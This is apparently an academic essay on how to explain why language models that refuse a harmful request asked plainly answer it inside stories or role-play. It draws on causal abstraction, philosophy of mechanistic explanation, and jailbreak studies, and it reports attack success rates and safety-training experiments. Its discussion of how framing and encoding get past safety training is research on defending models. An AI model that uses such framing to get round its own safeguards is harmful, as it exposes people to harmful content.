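The test can also distinguish networks that work differently. Geiger, Lu and colleagues applied it to two networks that classified whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The sentences came from a set built with a known logical procedure. A network based on BERT, an early language model, classified 88% of the test cases correctly, and the swaps showed that it partly followed the structure of that procedure. A simpler network got 46% right and showed no such structure.

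In principle, researchers could use swaps to find out how two accounts of framing vulnerability are related. Suppose they have located one variable for the character who is speaking and another for the balance between following instructions and being safe. They copy the character variable from a run on plain R into a run on R inside a story. If the balance moves toward safety and the model refuses, but the refusal disappears when they hold the balance fixed, then the character acts through the balance, and the two accounts would describe successive steps of one process. If the model refuses even with the balance held fixed, the character affects refusal in some other way. If the researchers cannot change one variable without changing the other, the two labels may name the same thing.

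Researchers cannot use this test in the same way for a coverage gap, because the training data are not a variable inside the finished network. To test the data's effect, they have to train models on different data.

### The objection that any network passes

Applying the test is harder than the addition example suggests, because a network seldom keeps one variable in its own set of neurons. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) discusses a network that judges whether two pairs of objects both match or both differ. A natural algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. Researchers found no set of neurons that held the result for one pair. But when they rotated the space of hidden states, so that each new axis combined many neurons, they found the algorithm's variables along the new axes.

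A rotation is one example of an *alignment map*, which translates hidden states into new coordinates. The researcher swaps one or more of these coordinates between runs and then translates back. The choice of map turns out to matter a great deal. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be as complicated as one likes, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

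- It is possible to list the inputs one by one, as with strings of text.
- No layer of the network loses information about the input.
- Every output is still reachable from every layer.
- The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

The proof relies on the fact that if a hidden state preserves the whole input, anything an algorithm could calculate from the input can also be calculated from the hidden state. A sufficiently complicated map can extract the sum of *a* and *b* even if the network never adds them, and can then produce a new hidden state that leads to the desired output. This makes the network appear to implement an algorithm that the map carries out.

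Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. In their task, a sentence describes one person giving something to another, and the model has to name the recipient. Their algorithm had one intermediate variable, the order of the names. With a complicated map, the algorithm reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on language models with random weights. One model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, yet the most complicated map fitted it almost perfectly at every stage of training. Linear maps, which only rotate the space, came close to a perfect fit only once the model had finished training.

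Unrestricted maps are a serious problem for the claim that the four accounts describe one process. With them, a researcher could find a "character" variable and a "balance" variable in almost any network that refuses plain requests and answers framed ones. Both accounts would pass and seem compatible, regardless of how the network produced this behavior.

Geiger, Harding and Icard compare the result to an older debate in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that almost any physical system implements any computation if "implements" is defined loosely enough. David Chalmers replied that a real implementation must match the computation part by part, including the causal relations among the parts. The new theorem is stronger than the older arguments because it applies even when the parts and their causal relations match.

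### Replies to the objection

Allowing only linear maps is the obvious reply, but it does not completely remove the problem. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Parasite Features* that even linear maps can make a network appear to use a variable that it does not use. The restriction also assumes that networks encode the relevant information in directions, which many researchers believe, though there is growing evidence of exceptions.

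They demonstrated this with a deliberately absurd hypothesis that the gender of a sentence's subject determines whether the verb is singular or plural, so "the man" would take "is" and "the woman" would take "are." A competent model does not work this way, but its hidden states contain one direction that separates men from women and another that makes plural verbs more likely. A map can join the two, so that swapping in a state from a sentence about a woman pushes the model toward "are." The swaps then support a rule that the model does not use in normal operation.

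A more worrying case involves a hypothesis that researchers had taken seriously, that Llama 3.1 8B carries a one when it adds two-digit numbers. Rotations alone had failed to find a carrying variable. Sutter, Yao and colleagues used a slightly more flexible map and found one that performed well in the swaps. But deleting the two dimensions it relied on reduced the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model hardly needed them. This is strong evidence but not proof, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

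The same thing could easily happen with frames. A model's states may contain one direction that separates stories from plain requests and an unrelated direction that affects refusal. A map that combined the two would seem to pick out a variable for the speaking character. Swapping that variable would change whether the model refuses, even if its refusals never depended on anything like a character. Successful swaps are therefore necessary but not sufficient to show that the variable is real.

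Another reply comes from Geiger, Harding and Icard, who accept the broad definition of implementation, under which a network may implement an algorithm in a minimal sense when some complicated map connects them. They argue that a good explanation must also predict what the network will do in new cases. For example, a child who really compares pairs by checking whether the items in each pair match should be able to do it with arrows after learning it with shapes and faces. If the child fails, the original test did not reveal the ability it seemed to reveal.

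This requirement gives some reason to doubt the complicated maps. In one experiment, Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, where its accuracy was low. Their theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that a learned map will work on new inputs. A variable for the speaking character should also have to work on kinds of stories that the researchers did not use to find it.

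*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) instead fixes the map in advance, so the search cannot adjust it to fit the hypothesis. This avoids the problem of an overly powerful learned map, but the results then depend on whether the fixed map is suitable.

Failures in the test can also be useful. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes a method that groups inputs by whether swaps between them have the effect the hypothesis predicts, instead of averaging all the results into one score. If researchers applied it to framed requests, they might find that one algorithm fits stories and another fits role-play. That would be evidence against treating framing vulnerability as a single phenomenon.

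All these tests require a researcher to specify a variable, the values it can take, and what should happen when it changes. The claim that the model took a different character to be speaking could be specified this way. But if the only sign of a different character is that the model answered R, the researcher has no separate variable to swap, and no test could show that the account is wrong.

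## The difference between explaining a failure and redescribing it

Molière made fun of doctors who explained that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", meaning a power to cause sleep. The answer is true, but anyone who asks the question already knows that much. Explanations of language models' behavior can easily have the same flaw. When a model answers R inside a story, someone may say that the story overrode its safety training. If the only evidence of overriding is that the model answered, this claim redescribes the failure without explaining it.

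Philosophers call the fact that an explanation is meant to explain the *explanandum*. A *redescription* restates the explanandum in other or more general words.

General statements are easy to mistake for explanations. Cummins (2000), in *"How does it work?" vs. "What are the laws?"*, argued that psychologists' laws mostly describe what needs to be explained. The Law of Effect, for example, holds that rewarding a behavior makes it more frequent. A pigeon that gets food for pecking a key will peck more often, and in Cummins's view the law only restates this in general terms. Psychologists usually call their laws "effects", which fits his argument. In the McGurk effect, people who watch a speaking mouth tend to hear the consonant that the mouth appears to form. Nobody would cite the McGurk effect to explain one listener's mistake, because the term only names that kind of mistake.

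A law can make exact predictions and still explain nothing about why it holds. Balmer's formula gives the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits:

wavelength = 3645.6 × n² / (n² − 4)

With n = 3, the formula gives about 6,562 ångströms, the wavelength of a red line in hydrogen's spectrum, but it doesn't explain why hydrogen emits light there. Cummins adds that people predicted the tides from tables for centuries, and that Newton's explanation did not improve the predictions. Conversely, we understand why a falling leaf swirls but cannot predict its path. Similarly, a program might predict very accurately which framed requests a model would answer without explaining why.

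Cummins goes too far if he means that citing a law never explains anything. In *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, Siegel and Craver describe Anna, who heats a balloon with a hair dryer until it pops. The ideal gas law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature, helps explain why the balloon popped. But it does not explain why gases expand when heated, since that is what the law states.

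If a developer finds a harmful answer to a request framed as a story, framing vulnerability may well explain that answer, because the model would probably have refused the request without the story. But framing vulnerability cannot explain why stories reduce refusal in general, which is what the four accounts are supposed to explain.

### Two machines that multiply

Cummins thinks the main job of psychology is to explain capacities, such as seeing depth or learning a language. Many effects are by-products of the way a system exercises a capacity, and they can show how the system does it.

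His example is two machines that multiply. M1 uses the method taught in school. To find 24 × 37, it works out 4 × 37 = 148 and 20 × 37 = 740, and adds them to get 888. M2 starts at zero and adds 37 twenty-four times. The machines always give the same answers, but they do different amounts of work, as the table shows.

| Multiplier | Partial products in M1 | Additions in M2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 1 | 6 |
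| 12 | 2 | 12 |
| 24 | 2 | 24 |
| 96 | 2 | 96 |
| 192 | 3 | 192 |

M2 takes about twice as long to multiply by 24 as by 12, while M1 takes about the same time for both. We can tell the two machines apart by these timings but not by a list of their answers, even though nobody would build a theory just to explain the timings.

Cummins also imagines a machine, M3, that calculates how long M2 would take and delays its answer to match. Someone timing the answers could mistake M3 for M2. But a researcher might find a way to disable the delay without disabling the multiplication. Or M3 might fail on very large numbers, if calculating the delay took longer than the delay itself.

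Several accounts of framing vulnerability can imply that a model refuses a request made plainly but answers it in a story, so refusal rates alone can't tell those accounts apart. Researchers need to look at what else changes. For instance, if the story changes the character the model plays, the opinions it gives on harmless subjects might change too. There is no obvious reason to expect that if the cause is a lack of stories in safety training.

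*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recommends this kind of investigation. It calls the contrast between studying a model's behavior and studying its mechanisms misleading, because unusual cases and patterns of breakdown can be characteristic of particular algorithms.

### From fitting the data to finding the parts

Craver (2006), in *When mechanistic models explain*, sets out several ways in which a useful model can fall short of an explanation. He is concerned with mechanistic explanations, which identify the parts of a system, what the parts do, and how they are organized to produce the explanandum. He distinguishes the following:

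- A *phenomenal model* matches a system's inputs and outputs but reveals nothing about what happens between them. Ptolemy's model of the heavens predicted where the planets would appear, but did not explain why they move.
- A *mechanism sketch* describes some of the parts or activities and leaves gaps.
- A *how-possibly model* describes parts that could produce the phenomenon, whether or not they exist. Two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can multiply, but most people don't multiply that way.
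- A *how-actually model* describes the parts, activities and organization that really do produce it.

Craver warns that *filler terms*, such as "encode", "inhibit" and "process", can hide the gaps in a sketch. These terms are harmless as long as everyone remembers that they are placeholders, but people who forget this have only an illusion of understanding. "Outweigh" could easily become a filler term in discussions of competing objectives if nobody says what is being compared or how.

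These labels cover two separate issues. Weiskopf (2011), in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*, points out that how-possibly and how-actually models differ in how well evidence supports them. A model can turn out to be correct even though it was only a guess when it was proposed. Filling in a sketch, however, changes the model itself by adding detail.

Craver's main example is the work of Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley on the action potential, the brief voltage spike that travels along a nerve cell. In 1952 they published equations that reproduced the spike's shape, speed and threshold, among other features, but they insisted that they had not explained how the cell's membrane lets ions through.

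In their equations, the ease with which sodium ions cross the membrane is proportional to

m³h

where m and h are numbers between 0 and 1 that vary with voltage and time. The expression has a natural physical reading. Suppose sodium can cross only when three particles have moved into position, each with probability m, and a fourth is not blocking the way, with probability h. If m is 0.9 and h is 0.5, the probability that sodium can cross is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.36.

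Hodgkin and Huxley had this picture in mind but did not treat the equations' success as evidence for it. They had used two variables because that made the curves easier to fit, and they thought "equations of very different form" would probably have predicted the cell's behavior equally well. In Craver's terms, the equations for m and h were a phenomenal model and the particles a how-possibly model. Hodgkin and Huxley also had a sketch, since they knew that ions crossing the membrane produced the spike.

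Later researchers proposed that the ions pass through channels with gates. At first "channel" was little more than a filler term. At meetings of the Biophysical Society between 1965 and 1973, prominent scientists would ask anyone who used the word to declare that it implied nothing about mechanism. Researchers eventually isolated the channel proteins, sequenced them, recorded currents through single channels, and blocked them with drugs. The standard account of how the channels open also explained a side effect, a tiny movement of charge that apparently plays no part in the cell's signaling.

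Craver draws general criteria for a real part from this history. The part should have a stable set of properties, exist under the conditions that the explanation concerns, and be relevant to the phenomenon. Researchers should also be able to detect it by independent methods and use it to change other things. There is no fixed threshold of evidence, and channels became harder to dismiss as the results accumulated.

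### What would happen under other conditions

One could reply that Hodgkin and Huxley were too modest, and that a model that fits the data this well is an explanation. Craver answers that mechanistic models are more useful for controlling things. He relies on the philosopher James Woodward's requirement that an explanation must let us answer *what-if-things-had-been-different questions*, meaning questions about how the outcome would change under various interventions, including ones nobody has made yet.

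This requirement rules out many good predictors. A rooster's crow predicts dawn, but making a rooster crow doesn't bring on the dawn. The requirement also favors deeper explanations, because they cover more changes. For example, someone who knows about sodium channels can explain why a cell stops producing spikes when a toxin blocks those channels.

Kanke's table of refusal rates shows what happens when a user switches between the framings he tested. It doesn't show what would happen with a new framing, or with the same model after further training. An explanation of framing vulnerability should cover at least some of these cases and identify conditions under which a story would make no difference.

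Successful interventions can also mislead. Siegel and Craver discuss a brain region that might be involved in completing a memory from a partial cue. The region may become active during the task only because it receives signals from the part that completes the memory. Removing it may impair memory because nearby tissue swells, and stimulating it may produce memories because the activity spreads to its neighbors. In each case, intervening on one thing changes the other, but the region isn't part of the mechanism. Editing a language model's hidden states carries a similar risk, since a large enough edit may change refusal by disrupting something else.

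### A definition of mechanistic interpretability

*Mechanistic interpretability* studies how trained neural networks produce their outputs. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines the field by four conditions its explanations must meet. The pen and cube examples in the table come from that paper.

| Condition | What it requires | An explanation that fails it |
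| --- | --- | --- |
| Model-level | It concerns the network itself, not the product built around it | The model did not answer because the provider's filter blocked the request |
| Ontic | It refers to real entities | The pen fell because the aether pushed a bottle into it |
| Causal-mechanistic | It gives a chain of causes, step by step and without gaps | The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten |
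| Falsifiable | It makes predictions that a test could prove wrong | The model answered because the frame was strong enough, where "strong enough" means only that the model answered |

The causal-mechanistic condition excludes several familiar kinds of explanation, such as those that cite a correlation (ice cream sales and shark attacks), a purpose (the heart exists to pump blood) or a general law (all metals expand when heated). The general law doesn't help explain why a particular metal rod expands when heated. A causal-mechanistic explanation is that the rod's atoms vibrate more vigorously, which increases the average distance between them.

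Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two ways an explanation can be faithful to a model. It is *behaviorally faithful* if it gives the same outputs, and *explanatorily faithful* if its intermediate steps match the model's own. A description of M2 is behaviorally faithful to M1, since both models give the right products. It isn't explanatorily faithful, because M2 adds 37 to a running total 24 times and M1 doesn't.

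Meeting the definition does not make an explanation true. A companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), points to a case in which two research teams gave apparently valid mechanistic explanations of the same model but proposed inconsistent mechanisms.

The companion paper therefore proposes further standards, one of which is that an explanation should be *hard to vary*. Let Acc(E) be the probability that an explanation E gives to the observed data, and let k(E) be the complexity of E. Then E is hard to vary if no small edit to it would increase

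log Acc(E) − k(E)

This helps with explanations that people adjust after seeing the results. Suppose an account gives even odds on whether a story within a story will lower refusal further or raise it again. After the experiment, its supporters add a clause stating that each extra layer lowers refusal further. The clause doubles the probability of the observed result, a gain of one bit, but specifying one direction out of two takes about one bit, so the account is no better than before. If the clause then turns out to be right about three deeper layers, where the odds were also even, the total gain is four bits, while the clause still takes only about one bit to specify.

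### Whether training history counts

The coverage-gap explanation is a claim about what safety training included, so it matters whether this definition excludes explanations based on training history. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not address the question directly. The closest case they mention is an explanation of *grokking*, in which a network that has memorized its training examples starts to handle new ones after much more training. The explanation was based on the efficiency of different circuits in the network. They classify it as non-ontic because the measure of efficiency was hypothetical, not because the explanation concerned training.

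Training examples are real, so a coverage gap could be ontic in the original paper's sense, which requires "real, physical entities". But the companion paper requires real entities within the model, and the training data are not in the model. The model-level condition also counts against a coverage gap, because it requires studying the network in isolation. A coverage gap also leaves out a long stretch of the causal chain between the examples missing from training and what the network does when it processes R. On the most natural reading, then, a coverage gap is not by itself an explanation in mechanistic interpretability.

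A coverage gap can still be an explanation. Siegel and Craver distinguish *etiological* explanations, which cite the causes that led to something, from *constitutive* explanations, which cite the parts and activities that make it up. Biologists similarly distinguish how a behavior came about from how it works, and mechanists accept both kinds of explanation. A coverage gap would be an etiological explanation, so someone who accepts it can still ask what mechanism inside the network resulted from the gap.

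### Five questions for any account

These distinctions suggest five questions to ask about an explanation of framing vulnerability.

1. Does the account add anything to a statement of the effect? "Stories get past the model's safeguards" does not.
2. Can researchers measure its key term without looking at the outcome? To claim that the character changed, they need some sign of the change other than the model's failure to refuse.
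3. Does it name parts and describe what they do? For a claim about training history, these would be the training examples and the changes they made to the network.
4. Does it predict the results of interventions that nobody has tried? The prediction should come before the result, and it should be possible for it to fail.
5. Are the parts it names really in the model, or in the training history if that is what the account describes? Fitting the model's behavior is not enough to establish this.

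The table applies the questions to the earlier examples. For the nerve cell, the thing to be explained is how the membrane's permeability to sodium changes with voltage.

| Question | Opium's sleep-inducing virtue | The 1952 equations alone | Hodgkin and Huxley's particles | Sodium channels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adds to the effect? | No | Only precision | Yes | Yes |
| Measurable without the outcome? | No | No, fitted to it | Not in 1952 | Yes |
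| Names parts and activities? | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Predicts untried interventions? | No | Some | Some | Many |
| Parts really there? | None named | None named | No | Yes |

The equations do much better than the sleep-inducing virtue, even though neither names any parts. Stating precisely what needs to be explained limits which mechanisms could be correct, and Siegel and Craver count this as progress.

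The same label can explain a failure or only redescribe it, depending on how someone uses it. On a *weak reading*, an account amounts to little more than the claim that the model failed in this kind of case. On a *strong reading*, it includes a claim about something researchers can measure without checking whether the model failed. "Safety training did not generalize to stories" is a weak reading of the coverage gap. "Safety training contained few harmful requests inside stories, and adding more would restore refusal" is a strong one. If a model answers R in a story, only the strong reading could still be false.

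### Whether good explanations have to be mechanistic

Two of the five questions are about parts, and Weiskopf would object to making them a requirement. He argues that psychologists have good explanations that do not describe mechanisms. One of his examples is ALCOVE, a model of how people sort things into categories. It compares a new object with remembered examples and uses "attentional gates" to give more weight to the features that matter for the task, such as color or shape. Researchers have tested it against human performance, and they can change its settings or damage it to see what happens.

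But there may be no place in the brain that corresponds to a gate, since attention could affect categorization through processes spread over many regions. JIM, a model of how people recognize objects from simple three-dimensional shapes, includes links that carry signals infinitely fast, which is physically impossible. Weiskopf thinks these models still explain, because they answer what-if questions and evidence can count for or against them, and he calls the insistence on mechanisms "mechanism imperialism". He adds that attentional gates meet Craver's own criteria for real parts, because they have stable properties and researchers can detect and manipulate their effects in several ways.

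Povich (2015), in *Mechanisms and Model-Based Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, replies that these models are mechanism sketches and that a spread-out part is still a part. Weiskopf had worried that the word "mechanism" would lose its meaning if it covered parts like these. Povich answers that it would still exclude collections of things that lack the right organization. He treats JIM's impossible links as a black box that stands for whatever binds features together in the brain. The links are useful for raising questions about it, but they explain nothing themselves.

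Povich also describes a brain-imaging experiment that tested one of JIM's assumptions, that the brain represents objects by their parts. Participants saw pairs of line drawings of objects. In some pairs, each drawing had half of the lines from every part, so both showed the same parts but shared no lines. In others, each drawing had a different half of the parts. Brain regions usually respond less to something when it is repeated. An area involved in object recognition responded less to the second drawing when it showed the same parts as the first, but not when it showed different parts. This suggests that the area represents objects by their parts.

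Siegel and Craver respond to similar criticism from Woodward and the philosopher Michael Rescorla by asking what a model is supposed to explain. A model of memory provides some constitutive explanation if it captures how the real process is organized, even when it leaves out the neurons, but none if it only summarizes which cues produce which memories. They deny that mechanists require every detail or that mechanists think more detail always improves an explanation.

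The two sides therefore disagree less than their slogans suggest. Both want answers to what-if questions and evidence beyond a good fit, and they differ mainly over whether widely distributed parts belong to a mechanism. Povich's broader use of "mechanism" is more practical for language models. A direction in a model's hidden states is usually spread across many numbers, so strictly requiring localized parts would exclude much of what interpretability researchers study. Williams and colleagues likewise argue that no level of description is uniquely mechanistic, which fits MacDougall-Shackleton's defense of hypotheses about higher levels.

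Even so, behavior may not be enough to choose between persona attribution and a rival account. Povich notes that brain imaging can help decide between psychological models that fit behavior equally well. Researchers with access to a language model's weights are in a better position than neuroscientists, because they can record every hidden state exactly, change any of them, and run the same experiment again.

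## What coverage gaps and competing objectives claim

Wei and colleagues proposed both accounts in 2023 without access to any model's weights or training data. They could only send prompts to GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 and read the replies, and they described their evidence as "indirect confirmation".

One prompt can easily fit the definitions of both accounts. It creates competing objectives if it sets safety against predicting text or following instructions, and it exposes a coverage gap if it lies outside the safety training data but within the range of pretraining.

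Wei and colleagues treated coverage gaps and competing objectives as compatible explanations, and their most effective prompts drew on both. One prompt combined two ingredients designed to set objectives against each other with an unusual encoding designed to fall outside safety training. On 32 harmful requests to Claude v1.3, the ingredients produced harmful answers 0%, 16% and 38% of the time when used separately, and 66% of the time when combined. These figures are rough because there were so few requests, but Wei and colleagues clearly expected the two kinds of weakness to work together.

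In *Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?*, Wei et al. expected scale to affect coverage gaps and competing objectives differently. GPT-3.5 Turbo usually couldn't follow encoded requests, while GPT-4 could and sometimes answered harmfully, so the more capable model had a gap that its predecessor lacked. Wei et al. thought larger models would still have competing objectives, because the conflict comes from what developers train the model to do.

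### What counts as unlike the training data

On the weak reading of the coverage gap, a model fails on framed requests because they are unlike its safety training. This is circular if the only sign that a request is unlike the training is that the model failed. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) comes close to this when it restates the account as safeguards failing to cover particular unsafe queries. By that definition, almost any successful attack reveals a coverage gap. But the paper also sorts attacks by the domains of language that training covered, which could provide an independent criterion.

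The strong reading needs a measure of distance between prompts that researchers choose before they see the results. It might be based on wording, genre, or the model's hidden states. The account then predicts that refusal becomes less likely as a prompt gets further from the nearest safety examples, and that adding new examples increases refusal more for nearby prompts than for distant ones.

Suppose the chosen measure of similarity places fairy tales close to detective stories and screenplays far from both. If the coverage-gap account is right, training the model to refuse harmful requests in detective stories should increase refusals more in fairy tales than in screenplays. If refusals increase equally in both, either the measure or the account is wrong. Choosing a new measure because it fits the result would protect the account only by making it easier to adjust after the fact.

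Genre may be a poor guide to which prompts a model processes similarly. In *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026) compared training examples by the hidden states they produce and looked for the main directions along which those states differ. Jailbreak families that looked different as text overlapped substantially by this measure. When only a few examples could be used, choosing them to cover these directions improved safety more efficiently than choosing them for varied wording.

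That is the kind of result the strong reading needs, because the measure was fixed before the training it helped to plan. But for the safety experiments, Kang and colleagues took the hidden state where the model chooses the first token of its answer, reasoning that the decision to refuse or comply is largely concentrated there. Two prompts could be close together there simply because the model is about to answer both. The distance would then partly measure the outcome it is supposed to predict. One way to avoid this problem would be to use hidden states from a copy of the model without safety training.

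### Failing to notice harm and failing to act on it

"Safety training did not cover stories" can mean two things. In a *recognition gap*, the model does not detect that a request is harmful when a story surrounds it. In an *action gap*, the model detects the harm but has learned to refuse only when the request comes without a story.

Training a model to label harmful requests inside stories, without showing it any refusals, should help with a recognition gap but do little for an action gap. Training it on refusals inside stories could help with both. That makes it the safer fix, but any improvement would be weaker evidence of which gap the model had.

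Asking a model whether a request is harmful is one way to try to tell the gaps apart, but judging a request is a different task from answering it. Models that nearly always recognized scientific misconduct still varied in how often they refused to help with it. This looks like an action gap, but a model might detect harm when asked to look for it and miss it while writing a story. Measuring the model's internal activity as it answers would avoid this problem. Chowdhury and colleagues set up a comparison for such measurements. They took requests that a model refused when asked plainly and separated those it stopped refusing in a role-play from those it still refused.

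Recognition can also fail during training. Developers often use a *cost model*, a separate network that scores answers for harm, to decide what to penalize. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) criticizes an earlier method for relying on cost models that react to keywords. If a cost model misses harm that a story expresses without the usual words, training will not penalize the harmful answer. The assistant could then have a coverage gap even though its training included plenty of harmful requests in stories, because covering a kind of prompt also requires the right training signal.

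### Objectives in training and objectives in the running model

On the weak reading of competing objectives, a model answers R because helpfulness outweighed the competing objective. If we know that it did only because the model answered, this explanation is another redescription of the model's behavior.

There are two places where a conflict could be found. One is the training reward, where developers put it deliberately. Many use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns to produce answers that score well according to people's preferences. Safe RLHF, as *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) sets it out, keeps helpfulness and harm separate and follows an explicit rule:

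maximize: average helpfulness − β × drift from the original model

subject to: average harm ≤ τ

Here β controls how strongly training discourages the model from changing, and τ is the permitted level of harm. Both averages are over the training prompts and the model's answers to them.

The balance between objectives and the range of training prompts are parts of the same formula, and both can affect how a model responds to framed requests. Suppose a harmful answer counts as 1, any other answer counts as 0, and τ, the limit on average harm, is 0.02. If 1% of the training prompts are harmful requests set in stories, a model could answer all of them, refuse every other harmful request, and still satisfy the rule with an average harm of 0.01. If none of the training prompts are set in stories, the rule doesn't limit how the model responds to requests that are.

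A model trained on two objectives doesn't necessarily represent them as two quantities and compare them whenever it reads a prompt. It may have learned only that some kinds of text call for refusal and others for an answer.

Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, found something like a conflict inside reward models, the networks that score answers during training, rather than inside an assistant. They trained 54 reward models from small language models, some on preferences about helpfulness, some on preferences about harmlessness, and some on both. Those trained on both often did worse than those trained on only one. In the models trained only on harmlessness, switching off the neurons most active for harmlessness lowered accuracy on safety tasks by 12 points and slightly improved it on helpfulness tasks.

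Nearly half of the neurons associated with one objective were also associated with the other. When Tanwar and Atanasova copied the activity of these shared neurons into a model trained on both objectives, activity from a helpfulness specialist and activity from a harmlessness specialist pushed the model in opposite directions.

So the two objectives can interfere within parts of a network. But a reward model only scores answers, and the assistant trained with it is a different network that may not have the same conflict. The shared neurons also suggest that changing one objective in an assistant could affect the other.

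The strong reading of competing objectives, as a claim about the running model, requires two quantities that researchers can measure and change separately, and a rule for weighing them. Let P be the pull toward doing what the prompt asks, H the harm the model detects, and w the weight it gives to harm. A simple rule would be that the model refuses when

w × H > P

The table applies this rule to R with invented numbers. In the last three columns, a researcher sets P or H to its value for the plain request, or doubles w, and changes nothing else.

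| Case | P | H | w | Result | P as in plain R | H as in plain R | w doubled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain R | 2 | 3 | 1 | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Story adds pull | 4 | 3 | 1 | Answers | Refuses | Answers | Refuses |
| Story hides harm | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | Answers | Answers | Refuses | Answers |
| Harm has no weight in stories | 2 | 3 | 0 | Answers | Answers | Answers | Answers |

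All three versions of the story produce the same failure, but they respond differently to the interventions. The version that adds pull is a case of competing objectives, the version that hides harm is a recognition gap, and the version in the last row is an action gap. To test for these patterns, researchers would have to estimate the rule from some requests and use it to predict the results for others, because the rule will fit any result if they adjust w after every answer.

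### R in an unfamiliar story

Suppose a developer finds that a model answers a harmful request, R, when it appears in a kind of story that the model's safety training did not include. The developer then trains the model to refuse other harmful requests in similar stories, and the model starts to refuse R there as well.

Those who favor the coverage gap will say that the new refusals filled it, while those who favor competing objectives will say that each refusal taught the model to put safety above the instruction to continue a story. Both accounts predict that the training would help, so its success gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

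Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play prompt that Wei and colleagues tried, including some that worked on GPT-4. They saw evidence that its developer, Anthropic, had trained it to refuse harmful role-play. They had classified these prompts under competing objectives, yet the apparent remedy was to extend safety training to role-play, which is the standard repair for a coverage gap. The model also refused a harmless request in the same role-plays, so it may have learned to refuse the role-play frame without learning to judge whether the request within it was harmful.

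More selective training could distinguish between the two accounts. A developer could train a model, without using stories, to refuse harmful requests that come with forceful instructions to comply, and then test it on harmful requests in stories. Refusals in stories should increase if the problem is a general imbalance between obedience and safety, but much less if it is a lack of stories in the training data. The developer could also train a second copy to refuse harmful requests in stories without forceful instructions, and then test whether it still refuses when a story includes them.

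Even these experiments cannot separate the accounts if the model never learned that harm should count as much in a story as it does elsewhere. Its training data would then have a gap about how to resolve a conflict. In the table's last row, w would be too low in stories because training never set it there. "Coverage gap" and "competing objectives" would both correctly describe this.

### Experiments that change the safety data

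The broadest recent evidence on how far safety training carries over comes from AI agents, which perform tasks instead of only answering questions. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (May 2026), Slutzky, Slor and colleagues trained agents to imitate either a teacher that performed tasks safely or one that ignored safety. They measured how much each agent's actions differed from its teacher's on the training tasks and on new ones. The table shows two of their settings. The errors are in different units, so they can be compared only within a setting.

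| Setting | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flying a simulated quadcopter | Avoids forbidden zones | 0.61 | 144.69 |
| Flying a simulated quadcopter | Ignores safety | 0.33 | 24.81 |
| Managing customer records (language model) | Follows safety rules | 16.48 | 25.94 |
| Managing customer records (language model) | Ignores safety | 15.77 | 16.93 |

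The language model learned both teachers' behavior about equally well on the tasks it had seen. On new tasks, its error barely rose with the unsafe teacher but rose by more than half with the safe one.

Slutzky and colleagues explain this with the *Lipschitz constant*, which measures how steep a relationship is. It is the largest possible ratio between a change in the correct behavior and the change in the task that caused it. When the constant is high, two similar tasks can require very different behavior, so examples of one are a poor guide to the other. For a simple class of control problems, they proved that

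safe constant ≥ c × unsafe constant, where c = α³ / (‖A‖ × (2 + 4 × ‖B‖² × ‖R⁻¹‖))

Here ‖A‖ measures how strongly the system's current state affects its next one, ‖B‖ how strongly actions affect it, and ‖R⁻¹‖ how lightly actions are penalized (this R is the matrix of action penalties, not the request). The factor α, which is at most 1, depends on how these features align. If α, ‖B‖ and ‖R⁻¹‖ are all 1, c is 1/(6‖A‖). It is then about 17 when ‖A‖ is 0.01 but only 0.67 when ‖A‖ is 0.25, so the theorem does not always guarantee that the safe behavior is steeper. In the simulations, however, the safe behavior was always steeper.

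A strong coverage account needs a quantity like the Lipschitz constant, which can be calculated without observing any model failures. How the result applies to R is less clear. The right response to R is a refusal in every story, so the correct behavior does not change with the frame. It changes sharply with the request, however, because replacing R with a harmless request may alter only a few words of the story and yet reverse the right response. Training on refusals in varied stories might therefore generalize well to new stories but make the model refuse too many harmless ones.

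Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026) make a comparison closer to framing in *Beyond Refusal Patterns*. They trained base models on refusals of 240 harmful questions, mixed with ordinary conversation. They then tested the models on other harmful questions, asked both directly and inside jailbreak templates, which include role-play. A second training set of the same size used the same 240 questions, but most of it showed a kind and honest fictional character answering questions about personality and everyday life. The table shows how often the models gave harmful answers on one of the benchmarks.

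| Model | Training | Plain question | Question in a template |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None added | 59.0% | 58.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Refusals | 2.5% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Safe character | 1.5% | 27.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | None added | 68.9% | 69.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Refusals | 1.0% | 15.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Safe character | 0.3% | 4.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | None added | 52.6% | 54.1% |
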